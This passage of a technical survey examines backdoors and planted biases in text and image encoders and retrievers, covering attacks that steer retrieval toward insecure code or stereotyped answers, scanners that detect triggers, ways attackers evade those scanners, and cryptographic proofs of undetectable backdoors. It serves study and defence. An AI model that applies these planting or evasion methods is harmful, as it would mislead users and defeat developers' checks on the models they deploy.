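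These models resemble encoders but often need further training before their embeddings are useful for comparing sentences. In *Apple of Sodom*, Chen, Xin and colleagues (2022) showed that a third party can plant a backdoor during that training. The same training also improves the embeddings, which would give developers a good reason to choose the altered version. The attack moved sentences containing the trigger to the attacker's chosen place in the embedding space with a success rate of up to 97.70%. Against classifiers built on the embeddings, it succeeded 91.2% of the time on average.

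Publishing such a model is easy. As a demonstration, Shen and colleagues uploaded one to Hugging Face, where anyone could download it. They clearly labelled it as backdoored and did not attack a real service. Hugging Face confirmed that the threat was serious.

### Backdoors in retrievers

A backdoor in a dense retriever can place a user's request close to a document that the attacker wants people to see. Li, Lin and colleagues tested this on coding assistants that look up existing code before writing new code (*Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, 2025). In their test, the attacker publishes an altered retriever and adds ten insecure pieces of code to the collection, less than 0.05% of the total. A common word in the user's request triggers the backdoor, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the request. Each of the three words the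 researchers tested appeared in 6% to 8% of requests.

The table shows the results for the word with the highest figures. BadCode and DeadCode are earlier attacks that Li and colleagues used for comparison.

| Attack | Insecure code in the top five | Insecure code in the top ten | GPT-4o wrote vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 17.56% |
| BadCode | 0.23% | 0.58% | 20.71% |
| DeadCode | 3.71% | 9.63% | 21.53% |
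| Li and colleagues' attack | 51.29% | 66.06% | 41.44% |

For requests without the chosen word, the altered retriever ranked the right code slightly higher than the clean one did, so a developer who tested only ordinary requests would have had no reason to suspect tampering.

The increase from 17.56% to 41.44% probably overstates the effect of the planted code. BadCode got the planted code into the top ten for fewer than one request in a hundred, yet GPT-4o still wrote vulnerable code more often than without an attack. For another of the three words, the rate with BadCode was 26.37%. Something other than the planted code must explain this rise, perhaps a difference between the groups of requests. Measured against BadCode, the increase in the table is still large, at about 21 percentage points instead of 24. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, judged whether the code was vulnerable.

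The paper is also inconsistent about what the attacker knew. Li and colleagues write that the 51.29% came from an attacker who could see the whole collection, but in their results table it is listed under one who could not. The figure for the other condition was 36.64%.

Xu and colleagues altered only the retriever, not the documents. They studied AI agents that search repeatedly, using what they have found to decide what to look up next. When the user's question contained the trigger, the retriever returned irrelevant passages instead of useful ones. The researchers scored answers by F1, which here measures how closely an answer matches the correct one. In one test with the encoder E5, the system scored 55.5 with the original retriever. With the altered one, it scored 54.0 on ordinary questions and 25.6 on triggered ones. Across two encoders and two sets of 1,000 questions, the trigger lowered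 the score by 18.8 to 30.9 points, while scores on ordinary questions changed by at most 1.92 points.

The trigger stayed active because this system sends the user's original question to the retriever along with each new query. A system that sent only the agent's own queries might lose the trigger after the first step.

Xu and colleagues also designed a version that keeps one chosen document in the results as the agent changes its queries. The document must already be in the collection, so the attacker doesn't write anything. Their tests used factual questions, but an attacker could presumably choose a genuine article with a political slant, so that only the selection of results would be manipulated.

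### A backdoor tied to social bias

Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025), in *Your RAG is Unfair*, designed a backdoor attack that combines an altered query encoder with planted documents. The system is meant to give a stereotyped answer when a question concerns the targeted group and contains the trigger. Questions about other groups should still get normal answers, even with the trigger. The paper scores the attack by the increase, compared with a clean system, in answers that contain words from a list of biased terms.

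The main experiments targeted Jews. In a text-generation test, the score was 90.05% for the targeted group and 6.92% for other groups. In a question-answering test, the scores were 75.09% and 12.67%. When the attack targeted women, elderly people or African Americans instead, the scores for stereotyped answers were between 72% and 76%.

The planted documents contributed about as much as the altered encoder. The score was 61.29% with the altered encoder alone and 59.20% with the planted documents alone, so the 90% figure does not measure the encoder's effect alone. The attack also weakened when the researchers trained the encoder further, as a developer might. The score fell to about 60% after only 10 to 20 training steps.

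In Bagwe and colleagues' tests, the share of ordinary searches with a correct result in the top five fell from 90.22% to 82.19%, and question-answering accuracy fell from 78.93% to 71.12%. They describe the loss on ordinary searches as minimal, but it was large enough to notice, and a developer comparing several encoders might have rejected this one for its poor performance.

The backdoor may also have affected answers when its trigger was absent. Bagwe and colleagues report a score of 22.02% for ordinary questions about the targeted group, where lower is better for the attacker. If this is the same measure, the system gave noticeably more biased answers even without the trigger. However, the paper uses the measure inconsistently, and in another test it reports a score of 87.10% for a clean system.

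### Whether ordinary inputs really keep their places

The evidence that backdoors can affect ordinary inputs is better for image generators, which use a text encoder to interpret the user's description. Chen and Zhu (2026) examined an encoder with a backdoor that, when triggered, makes the generator produce black-and-white pictures (*When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*). The backdoor should have had no effect without the trigger, but the altered system produced a colour picture when asked for "a black and white photo of a cat".

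Chen and Zhu measured how far each description had moved by comparing its embeddings from the two encoders:

$$\text{drift}(x)=1-\cos\big(f(x),f^{*}(x)\big)$$

None of the descriptions contained the trigger, but those that mentioned a black-and-white style had moved, on average, 9.43 times as far as neutral ones. The ratio was 3.17 for a backdoor that produces blurred pictures and 1.50 for one that produces dogs. A backdoor can therefore distort the area around its target while leaving the rest of the space almost unchanged.

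Benchmarks can easily miss such local damage. Suppose an encoder scores 0.50 on a benchmark and 1% of the test queries concern the targeted subject. If the score on those queries halves to 0.25, the overall score falls only to 0.4975. Chen and Zhu argue that this kind of averaging explains why earlier studies found so little effect on ordinary inputs.

If retrievers behave the same way, a backdoor aimed at a social group could also change ordinary searches about that group. Chen and Zhu did not test retrievers or social groups. Their attackers also had no particular reason to protect descriptions close to the target, so a more careful attacker might do less damage to them.

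### Watermarks

Some researchers plant hidden structure in embeddings for a legitimate purpose. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral sell embeddings through paid APIs. A customer can send in many texts, collect the embeddings and use them to train an imitation of the encoder at low cost. In *Are You Copying My Model?*, Peng, Yi and colleagues (2023) proposed a watermark, EmbMarker, that lets the seller prove the copying.

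The seller keeps a secret list of words and a secret vector $w$. Before sending out the embedding $e$ of a text, it mixes in some of the secret vector:

$$e'=\frac{(1-Q)\,e+Q\,w}{\lVert(1-Q)\,e+Q\,w\rVert}$$

$Q$ is the number of listed words in the text divided by a maximum, capped at 1. Most texts contain none of the words, so their embeddings stay the same. If the maximum is three, a text with one listed word has $Q=1/3$. With $e$ = (1, 0) and $w$ = (0, 1), the customer receives (0.89, 0.45) for that text. With two listed words the result is (0.45, 0.89), and with three it is $w$.

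An imitation trained on these embeddings also learns to place texts containing the listed words closer to the secret vector. To check a suspected copy, the seller sends it some texts full of listed words and some without any. If the first group's embeddings are closer to the secret vector, the suspected model is probably a copy. Peng and colleagues found that the watermark carried over to the imitation and had little effect on the embeddings' usefulness. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) describes the check in more detail.

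This works like a backdoor but has a different purpose. It carries over to the copy even though the copier trains a separate model and never has the original weights. A harmful association might spread the same way, from one encoder to others trained on its outputs, without the later developers knowing.

*WARDEN* (2024) showed that a copier can recover EmbMarker's secret vector and remove it from the embeddings, and proposed using several secret vectors instead of one. *WET* (2024) pointed out that rewording the texts could still remove the listed words, and replaced the word list with a secret mathematical transformation of every embedding. Another successor, EspeW, marks only a few of the numbers in each embedding, according to *From Essence to Defense* (2025). *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) continues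 this work.

So hidden structure can survive copying, but people who know what kind to look for can sometimes remove it. The copiers in these studies know what kind to look for, while a developer who downloads an encoder usually doesn't know whether it contains anything hidden.

### A skew without a trigger

Backdoors are a poor tool for influencing what millions of people read, because they act only when the trigger appears. A skew on ordinary inputs would reach everyone who searches for the subject. The argument that someone could plant one covertly starts from Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which a short retraining made an encoder that had favoured documents about men favour documents about women:

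1. Someone who controls an encoder's weights can change its skew.
2. The change has little effect on benchmark scores.
3. The skew carries over to questions and documents that the attacker did not train on.
4. A publisher could therefore hide such a skew from the developers who adopt the encoder.

Kim and colleagues clearly changed the skew, at least for gender and politics, and found similar trends in a second encoder, E5-base-v2. They needed access to the weights, which an encoder's publisher always has. A company that offers its encoder only through a paid API could make the change without letting anyone inspect the altered weights.

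The benchmark evidence is weaker because it covers only moderate changes. Kim and colleagues reported scores on public retrieval tasks for the encoders that balanced a complete system, but not for the one whose skew reached 1.00. On a smaller question-answering test, accuracy held up under light retraining but fell as the retraining became heavier. Retraining on politics also reduced performance more than retraining on gender. The encoder that balanced Llama 3.1 8B on political questions scored about 9% lower on the retrieval tasks than the original encoder. An attacker who wanted to rank near the top of a leaderboard would probably have to accept a moderate skew, but that was enough to change the answers of even the largest language model in the study.

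The skew also carried over to new document collections and new questions, but the new questions were of the same kind as the training questions, such as requests for the name of a famous person. It's unclear whether an encoder retrained this way would also rank women's CVs higher. Heavy retraining also made the results less predictable, because the skew of the answers no longer rose steadily with the skew of the document collection.

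The claim that a planted skew could stay hidden goes furthest beyond the evidence. Kim and colleagues worked openly. Their retrained encoders could pass a test of relevance, but a simple bias test, such as searching for famous athletes and counting the women in the results, would reveal the change. A hidden skew would have to pass that kind of test too, and Kim and colleagues did not try to build one that could.

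An attacker might instead choose a subject that nobody tests, such as a trade dispute or a single company's safety record. A narrow skew should be easier to hide, since it affects few of the queries in any benchmark, but it would also affect fewer searches. If 2% of a million daily searches concern the subject and the skew changes the top result in a tenth of those, it changes the top result of 2,000 searches a day. It is uncertain whether an attacker can skew one subject this narrowly without disturbing related ones, given the damage that Chen and Zhu found around the targets of backdoors.

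Researchers have therefore already built something very close to a moderate skew that relevance benchmarks miss. A skew that also passes bias tests is plausible, but Kim and colleagues' experiment does not demonstrate one.

A skew that needs no trigger would also be easier to deny than a backdoor. A publisher would struggle to explain why one meaningless string sends unrelated texts to the same place in the embedding space. But Kim and colleagues' encoder was skewed on gender and politics before they changed it. A publisher who planted a skew of similar size could blame the training data, and the skew's size would not disprove that.

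## Looking for a planted trigger, and proofs that some cannot be found

A backdoor should be easier to find than a planted skew because unrelated inputs that contain the trigger all get nearly the same embedding. Anyone who knows the trigger can confirm the backdoor in seconds, but a developer who downloads the encoder has to search for the trigger.

Scanners for ordinary classifiers look, for each label, for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier give that label to every image. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, it is probably the target of a backdoor. An encoder has no labels to test, and the person scanning it may not know what others will use it for.

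Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, tried the obvious workaround of building a classifier on the suspect encoder and scanning that. Their image encoder had a backdoor whose target was a picture of the digit one. They built three classifiers on it, for house numbers, everyday objects and traffic signs. Neural Cleanse, a standard scanner, flags any classifier that scores above 2. The house-number classifier scored 2.18, but the other two scored 1.23 and 1.49. A second scanner also flagged only the house-number classifier. The workaround therefore succeeds only if the developer happens to pick the attacker's task. It doesn't work when a developer uses CLIP with written descriptions, because there is no trained classifier to scan.

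Another approach trains a detector on many models known to be clean or backdoored. One such method needs 2,048 of each. A single backdoored encoder can take 48 hours to train. At that rate, training the backdoored half alone would take about 11 years on one machine.

### Measuring the smallest trigger

Feng and colleagues' own scanner, DECREE, examines the encoder directly. It relies on how much a trigger increases the similarity between embeddings. In a clean encoder, the embeddings of random photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.22, and adding the trigger raised it only to 0.29. In a backdoored encoder, the trigger raised it from 0.24 to 0.99.

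DECREE tries to reconstruct a trigger that has this effect. It adjusts a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1 for how far the pattern replaces the original image $x$:

$$x'=(1-m)\,x+m\,t$$

The search then looks for the smallest mask that still makes the altered images nearly identical to the encoder $f$:

$$\text{minimise}\ \sum m\quad\text{while the average of}\ \cos\big(f(x'_p),f(x'_q)\big)\ \text{stays above}\ 0.99$$

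Every encoder has a pattern that does this, since a mask covering the whole picture makes all the images the same. DECREE therefore looks for the smallest such pattern and flags the encoder if it covers less than a tenth of the picture. The test takes 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders, and it also works with images unrelated to the encoder's training data.

The test included only backdoors that worked well, so weaker ones may be harder to find. Feng and colleagues also trained one backdoor to evade DECREE. Its reconstructed trigger covered 14% of the image, which was large enough to avoid detection, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. They count this as evidence that the method is robust, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a backdoor that works about 70% of the time is still useful to an attacker.

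DECREE may also miss triggers that spread faintly over the whole image. Similarly, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that, across the field, tools that reconstruct triggers work well when attackers reuse the same patch but struggle when the trigger differs from image to image.

### Searching for words

DECREE can't handle text triggers, because a program can't change a word slightly and see whether that helps, as it can by making a pixel slightly redder. Trying every possible trigger soon becomes impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion triggers of two tokens and 125 trillion of three.

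In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) search for trigger words in pretrained language models such as BERT. They start from three similarities they measured in a clean and a backdoored BERT.

| Texts compared | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary texts | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Two texts that both contain the trigger | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| The same text with and without the trigger | 0.97 | 0.08 |

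Patronus begins with several random words and adds each one to a set of clean texts. It then replaces the words step by step, looking for ones that pull the texts containing them together and push them away from all the others. To avoid testing every word in the vocabulary, it estimates how much replacing the current word $t$ with another word $w$ would change the loss:

$$\text{estimated change}=(e_w-e_t)\cdot\nabla L$$

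Here $e_w$ and $e_t$ are the two words' input embeddings, and $\nabla L$ measures how the loss changes when $e_t$ changes slightly. Suppose $e_t$ is (0.2, 0.5) and $\nabla L$ is (1, −2). A word at (0.1, 0.9) gives −0.1 − 0.8 = −0.9, and a word at (0.6, 0.4) gives 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Patronus would choose the first word, because a lower loss means a more trigger-like word. Its last step is to check each candidate against the last two rows of the table.

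Finding one trigger is enough to flag a model, but finding all of them is harder and depends on how the model splits words into tokens. Patronus recovered 99% to 100% of single-token triggers, but only 77% to 86% of triggers that were whole words split into several tokens.

Defenders can also use the recovered triggers to repair the model, by retraining it until a text gets the same embedding with or without a trigger. In one test with BERT on film reviews, this barely changed accuracy and cut the attack's success rate from 99.6% to 9.0%, close to the 8.0% that ordinary errors produce in a clean model.

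These tests covered attacks that tie particular words to fixed points in the embedding space, including the one by Shen and colleagues. A search for words would find much less if the trigger were, for example, a writing style. The whole-word search also uses a list of 7,000 words, which an attacker could read.

### Searching for a vector instead of a word

*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AMDET, a scanner for the text encoders of image-and-text models such as CLIP. AMDET inserts an extra vector $v$, rather than a word, at the start of a text, where a word's input embedding would normally go. Unlike a word, a vector can change gradually, so the program can improve it in small steps.

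AMDET looks for a side effect of backdoors inside the encoder. The vectors of a text's tokens normally differ. When a trigger is present, the attention heads concentrate on it, so all the tokens take on its content and their vectors become alike, with an average similarity of about 0.8. The search minimises

$$L(v)=-A(v)+\lambda D(v)+\gamma R(v)$$

$A$ is the similarity among the token vectors when $v$ is present. $D$ is the similarity between the text's embeddings with and without $v$. $R$ is the similarity between the suspect encoder's embedding and a reference model's embedding of the same text, both with $v$ present. $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ weight the last two terms. A low total means $v$ makes the token vectors alike, changes the text's embedding, and doesn't have the same effect on the reference model.

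To run AMDET, the developer needs the encoder's weights, about 4,000 ordinary texts, which a chatbot can write, and a reference model that the developer can assume to be clean. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, its target or the downstream task. A scan takes five or six minutes on one graphics card. Wang and colleagues describe this as detection without prior knowledge, which slightly overstates it because the method relies on the clean reference model. When they removed the comparison with that model, AMDET found none of the backdoors.

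A developer can compare an altered copy of CLIP with OpenAI's original, but may have nothing to compare an encoder with if no trustworthy related model exists. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar problem for language models, where most earlier trigger detectors need models already known to be clean.

Wang and colleagues also tested backdoors trained to keep the token vectors apart, and AMDET still found about 97% of them. But the attacker in that test countered only one of AMDET's checks, and all the backdoors used a fixed trigger that works in any text.

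### Watching one image at a time

A developer who can't examine the weights can still check each input as it arrives. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, do this for images:

1. Divide the image into 256 squares and blank them out one by one in random order.
2. Compute an embedding after each step, stopping when three quarters of the squares are blank.
3. Group the embeddings by similarity, and flag the image if they form more than one group.

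As blank squares cover more of an ordinary image, its embedding changes gradually. If the image contains a trigger, the embedding hardly changes at first, because the encoder is responding only to the trigger. Once the squares cover enough of the trigger, the backdoor stops working and the embedding changes abruptly.

This method needs only the image and the encoder's output, so it could in principle work with an encoder offered through a paid API. But each image requires about 190 embeddings instead of one. The method also can't show in advance that an encoder has no trigger, because it can detect one only when an image containing it arrives.

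### What a positive result means

The four methods need different kinds of access, and their error rates are not directly comparable.

| Method | Access needed | Tested on | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | Weights and some images | 444 image encoders | 330 of 333 backdoored encoders | 2 of 111 clean encoders |
| Patronus | Weights and some clean text | 436 backdoored language models | 435 of 436 | No clean models in this test |
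| AMDET | Weights, ordinary texts and a reference model | 3,600 text encoders | 79% to 98%, depending on the model and attack | About 13% for CLIP and LongCLIP, none for SigLIP |
| BackdoorIDS | One image and its embeddings | Four attacks on image encoders, one of them on two different encoders | 83% to 97% of images with a trigger | 17% to 28% of clean images |

The false-alarm rates for AMDET follow from its reported precision and the equal numbers of clean and backdoored models in the test.

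Even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 published encoders contain a backdoor. A scanner that finds 92% of backdoors and wrongly flags 13% of clean encoders would flag about 9 of the 10, along with about 1,300 clean ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged encoders would have a backdoor.

False alarms are also a problem when a system checks every input. In one test with CLIP, BackdoorIDS cut the attack's success rate from almost 100% to 4%. But it also rejected many clean images, which lowered accuracy on them from 61% to 47%.

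Some false alarms come from real backdoor-like behavior rather than measurement error. Wang and colleagues ran their search on OpenAI's official CLIP text encoder and found a vector that, when inserted into descriptions for an image generator, made it produce nearly the same picture whatever else the description asked for. They found no sign that anyone had planted the vector, and call it a natural backdoor feature. They compare it to universal adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that can fool a model on almost any input.

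To separate natural features from planted ones, AMDET examines how $L(v)$ responds to small changes in $v$. The loss usually forms a smooth bowl around a planted backdoor, rising in every direction, while the surface around a natural one is irregular. AMDET measures how much of the surrounding surface curves upwards and flags the encoder only if the share is at least 80%. In one set of tests, lowering the threshold to 60% caught every backdoor, but only 63% of the flagged models had one.

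A positive result from a trigger search is therefore evidence of a weakness but not of tampering. The natural vector in CLIP may not correspond to any word, so users might not be able to activate it by typing. A developer who gets a positive result should try to recover an actual trigger and check whether a trusted earlier version of the encoder responds to it. An attacker might also try to give a planted backdoor the irregular surface of a natural one, which Wang and colleagues did not test.

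### Attackers who know the test

Scanners for language models that generate text can also examine the model's output, which may reproduce parts of its training text. One scanner samples a suspect model's output and looks for traces of the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea and found only one relevant sample in 512. An encoder produces no text, so even this weak evidence is unavailable.

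Reading the weights may be more promising. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that looks for triggers in a fine-tuned language model's weights without running the model. It often ranks one of the trigger's tokens first in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. But an attacker who knows the method can suppress the signal it relies on during training without weakening the backdoor.

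An encoder can also pass inspection and misbehave only after a developer fine-tunes it. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) showed this for image encoders. Developers should therefore test the finished application as well as the encoder they downloaded.

### Cleaning without finding anything

A developer can treat every downloaded encoder as suspect and clean it without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. One way is distillation, which trains a second encoder (the student) to imitate the suspect one (the teacher) on clean data. Clean data do not contain the trigger, so the student has little opportunity to learn how the teacher responds to it.

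Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, tested distillation against two attacks on four image datasets. It cut the attacks' average success rate, the share of triggered images that had the attacker's intended effect, from 80.87% to 27.51%, while accuracy fell by 6.35%.

The result of distillation depends on the student's initial weights. A student copied from the suspect encoder is accurate but already contains the backdoor, while one with random weights has no backdoor but performs poorly if the developer has little clean data. Training a new student briefly on the clean data before distillation was the best compromise. Fine-tuning the teacher on clean data first also helped.

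In *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2024) start with random weights and focus on the teacher's later layers, where they found most of the useful information. With less than 5% of the clean data, their method reduced attack success more than seven earlier methods did. They also tried to remove backdoors with the triggers DECREE reconstructs. These were good enough to identify a backdoored encoder, but not close enough to the real triggers for the encoder to fully unlearn the backdoor.

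Distillation removes only behaviour that the clean data don't activate. EmbMarker's watermark survives copying because the copier's texts contain some of the secret words. A planted skew that acts on ordinary inputs would probably survive too, because the student learns from those inputs.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some models can contain backdoors that even better scanners could not find, assuming that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe.

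In their example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to turn any rejection into an approval with a tiny change to the application, such as different last digits in the loan amount. It could then sell this service to applicants. The bank can test the model before using it.

Let $h$ be a model from honest training and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. A test $D$ examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a reasonable time,

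$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\big|\ \text{is negligible}$$

If a test flags 5% of honestly trained models, it will also flag about 5% of backdoored ones, so its result doesn't help tell them apart. "Reasonable time" means the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial.

The definition has two versions. In the black-box version, the tester can only send inputs to the model and see its answers. In the white-box version, the tester also has the complete model, including every weight.

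### Hiding a backdoor behind a signature

The black-box proof uses digital signatures, which let people check who wrote a message. The signer produces signatures with a secret key, and anyone can check them with a public key. Someone without the secret key has practically no way to produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid ones.

The attacker treats each input as a message $m$ followed by a space $z$ that might contain a signature, and adds a signature check to the model:

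$$\tilde h(m,z)=\begin{cases}\text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m\\ h(m,z) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The attacker activates the backdoor by signing $m$ and putting the signature in $z$. In a loan application, $z$ could be details that hardly affect the decision.

The bank could find the backdoor by guessing a valid signature, but the chance is tiny. If one in $2^{128}$ possible values were valid, a billion random guesses a second for a century would have about a 1 in $10^{20}$ chance of finding one. Cleverer guessing doesn't help, because an efficient way to find such an input would also be a way to forge signatures. The backdoored model is therefore as accurate as the original on any test the bank can run.

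This proof works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The construction isn't designed to hide the signature check, so someone who reads the weights might notice it, but they still couldn't produce an input that activates it.

The argument also applies to models whose output isn't a label. The same check could make an encoder return a chosen vector, and a customer who could only send it texts would have no practical way to find out. The black-box case therefore matters for encoders that companies sell through an API. An attacker could hide the signature in small features of the text, such as how an address is written.

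### A backdoor that survives full inspection

The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. It concerns a method called random Fourier features, which produces a small network of the form

$$h(x)=\text{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\right)$$

The trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ and numbers $b_i$ at random and leaves them alone. Training sets only the weights $w_i$.

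A dishonest trainer follows this procedure, except that the random numbers aren't really random. The trainer picks a secret vector $k$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i\cdot k$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to any input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by half a turn. This reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore of their sum, which flips the answer.

Suppose a network has two cosines, with angles of 0.1 and 0.3 of a turn and weights of 1 and 0.5. The sum is 0.809 − 0.155 ≈ 0.65, so the network approves the loan. Adding $k$ changes the angles to 0.6 and 0.8. The sum becomes −0.65, and the network rejects the loan.

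Someone who knows $k$ can see the pattern immediately, but to anyone else the vectors look like ordinary random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a method for telling the two kinds apart without $k$ would also solve a problem about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which are regular grids of points. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of such problems to design encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The backdoor stays hidden even from a tester who has all the weights, the training data and the supposedly random numbers.

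A second construction does the same for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs. Its proof relies on a different assumption, that it is hard to find a hidden group of fully connected points in a large random graph.

With this kind of backdoor, anyone who sees an input before and after activation can subtract one from the other to recover $k$, then use it on any other input. The signature version does not have this weakness.

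### How far the proofs reach

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk of a backdoor. That follows for the models in their proofs, but their white-box proof does not cover modern encoders. The first layer of their networks stays random, whereas developers train every layer of a typical encoder over many steps. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

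"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that signature backdoors can survive fine-tuning. Any network has an equivalent, one layer deeper, that gradient descent does not change, whatever the training data. But a developer who fine-tuned an encoder and saw no change at all would have good reason to be suspicious.

The proofs also show that undetectable backdoors are possible, not that anyone has put one in a published encoder. Most of the backdoors in the scanner tests are detectable because their makers did not use cryptography. The black-box proof depends on the model changing its behaviour only for inputs that testers can't find, so it does not apply to a skew that affects ordinary searches, where anyone can observe the results.

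### Safety without detection

A developer may still be able to prevent backdoors that can't be found, or make them harmless. The trainer could, for example, prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training procedure. It would also have to show that it didn't choose the random numbers, since those alone can carry a backdoor. This approach suits a customer who rents computing power for a known procedure. It is much harder when the trainer also supplies the expertise and chooses the method, as publishers of encoders usually do.

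Another option is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers, which can disrupt a trigger that relies on small, precise changes. The developer has to know roughly how large those changes are. An attacker who expects the noise can use larger changes, and enough noise to disrupt those may ruin the model's ordinary performance.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out that this defence also fails if an attacker corrupts the answers for all the inputs near a chosen one, because it averages over those answers. They propose removing the backdoor without first finding it, and compare this to washing germs off one's hands.

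Their starting point is an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program $P$ adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 48, choose a random number, say 90, and ask the program for three other sums:

- 37 + 90 = 27
- 48 − 90 = 58
- 27 + 58 = 85

The random number cancels out, leaving the correct answer, 85. An attacker may have corrupted the answer to 37 + 48, but the program almost never receives that question. If errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

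Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to machine learning. If the true answers follow a simple rule, such as a linear function, the developer can work out the answer for one input from the answers for several others. The developer sends the model random inputs that look like ordinary data and combines its answers. Most of these answers will be accurate, because the model has to be accurate on ordinary data to pass basic tests. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the final answer will be essentially the same whether or not the model has a backdoor. The method doesn't require access to the weights.

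The proof assumes nothing about the suspect model, but it requires the task's true answers to be close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions, such as small decision trees. There is little reason to think that a document's relevance to a query follows such a simple rule, so the method does not yet offer a way to clean a dense retriever. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no method of this kind can work for every possible task, but they describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could lead to practical defences.

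## Looking for a planted skew that has no trigger

A skew that acts on ordinary searches can't be hidden the way a cryptographic backdoor can, because anyone who searches for the right subject will see its effect. It is hard to find because that subject could be anything. A developer who finds a skew still has to work out whether somebody planted it.

### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What a developer can establish | What remains open |
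|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The size of a skew on a chosen subject, and whether the encoder has changed since an earlier date | Skews on untested subjects, and whether the provider treats test queries like any others |
| Weights | Also how the encoder differs from an earlier version or a reference model | Which of the two is skewed, and why |
| Weights and training data | Also whether the published data and recipe produce the skew | Whether the people who assembled the data intended it |

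In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how many queries each could make, how large it was and how much of the audited model it could see. In one task, the auditor estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. For all but small auditors, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it without seeing the internals.

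In another task, a dishonest company sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, no matter how many queries they made, but seeing the raw score and the hidden layers helped.

Both results come from small classifiers with five inputs, but the reasoning carries over to encoders. A skew on a known subject is also a difference between averages, so a developer can measure it through an API about as well as with the weights. Having the weights helps more if the provider might cheat, because a provider could recognise a published test and answer it with a clean encoder. A developer who runs the encoder locally knows that the tests and the application use the same file.

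Customers can also use queries to check whether a provider runs the model it advertises. *The TellTail of Embeddings* (2026) shows that ordinary queries can identify which encoder a retrieval system uses.

They can also reveal later changes. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, asked chat models the same questions before and after altering their hidden instructions to favour a religion or a conspiracy theory. They embedded the answers and tested whether the average embedding had moved. The test was correct in 95% to 100% of comparisons. An encoder should be easier to monitor, because it normally gives the same text almost the same vector every time. A developer can save the vectors of a few thousand texts and recompute them each month to check for changes. This detects a skew that the provider adds later, but not one present from the start.

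### How many pairs a test needs

To measure a skew on a chosen subject, a developer can run a paired test, which changes one cue at a time. The number of pairs it needs is approximately

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha}+z_{\text{power}})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest average shift the developer wants to detect, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences between paired results. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power (the chance of detecting the shift), the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84.

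Suppose the developer measures the political lean of the top ten results. A shift of 0.05 then means that a right-leaning article replaces a left-leaning one in one search out of four. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the test needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25/0.0025, or about 784 pairs. With the same standard deviation, detecting a shift of 0.023, the smallest pull that Tang and colleagues found in their paired political queries, would take about 3,700 pairs.

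The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs about the same news story tend to give similar results. Tang and colleagues wrote an average of 3.7 pairs per story, so they grouped pairs by story when calculating margins of error. If results from the same story had a correlation of 0.3, a test would need 1 + 2.7 × 0.3 = 1.81 times as many pairs, or about 1,420 instead of 784.

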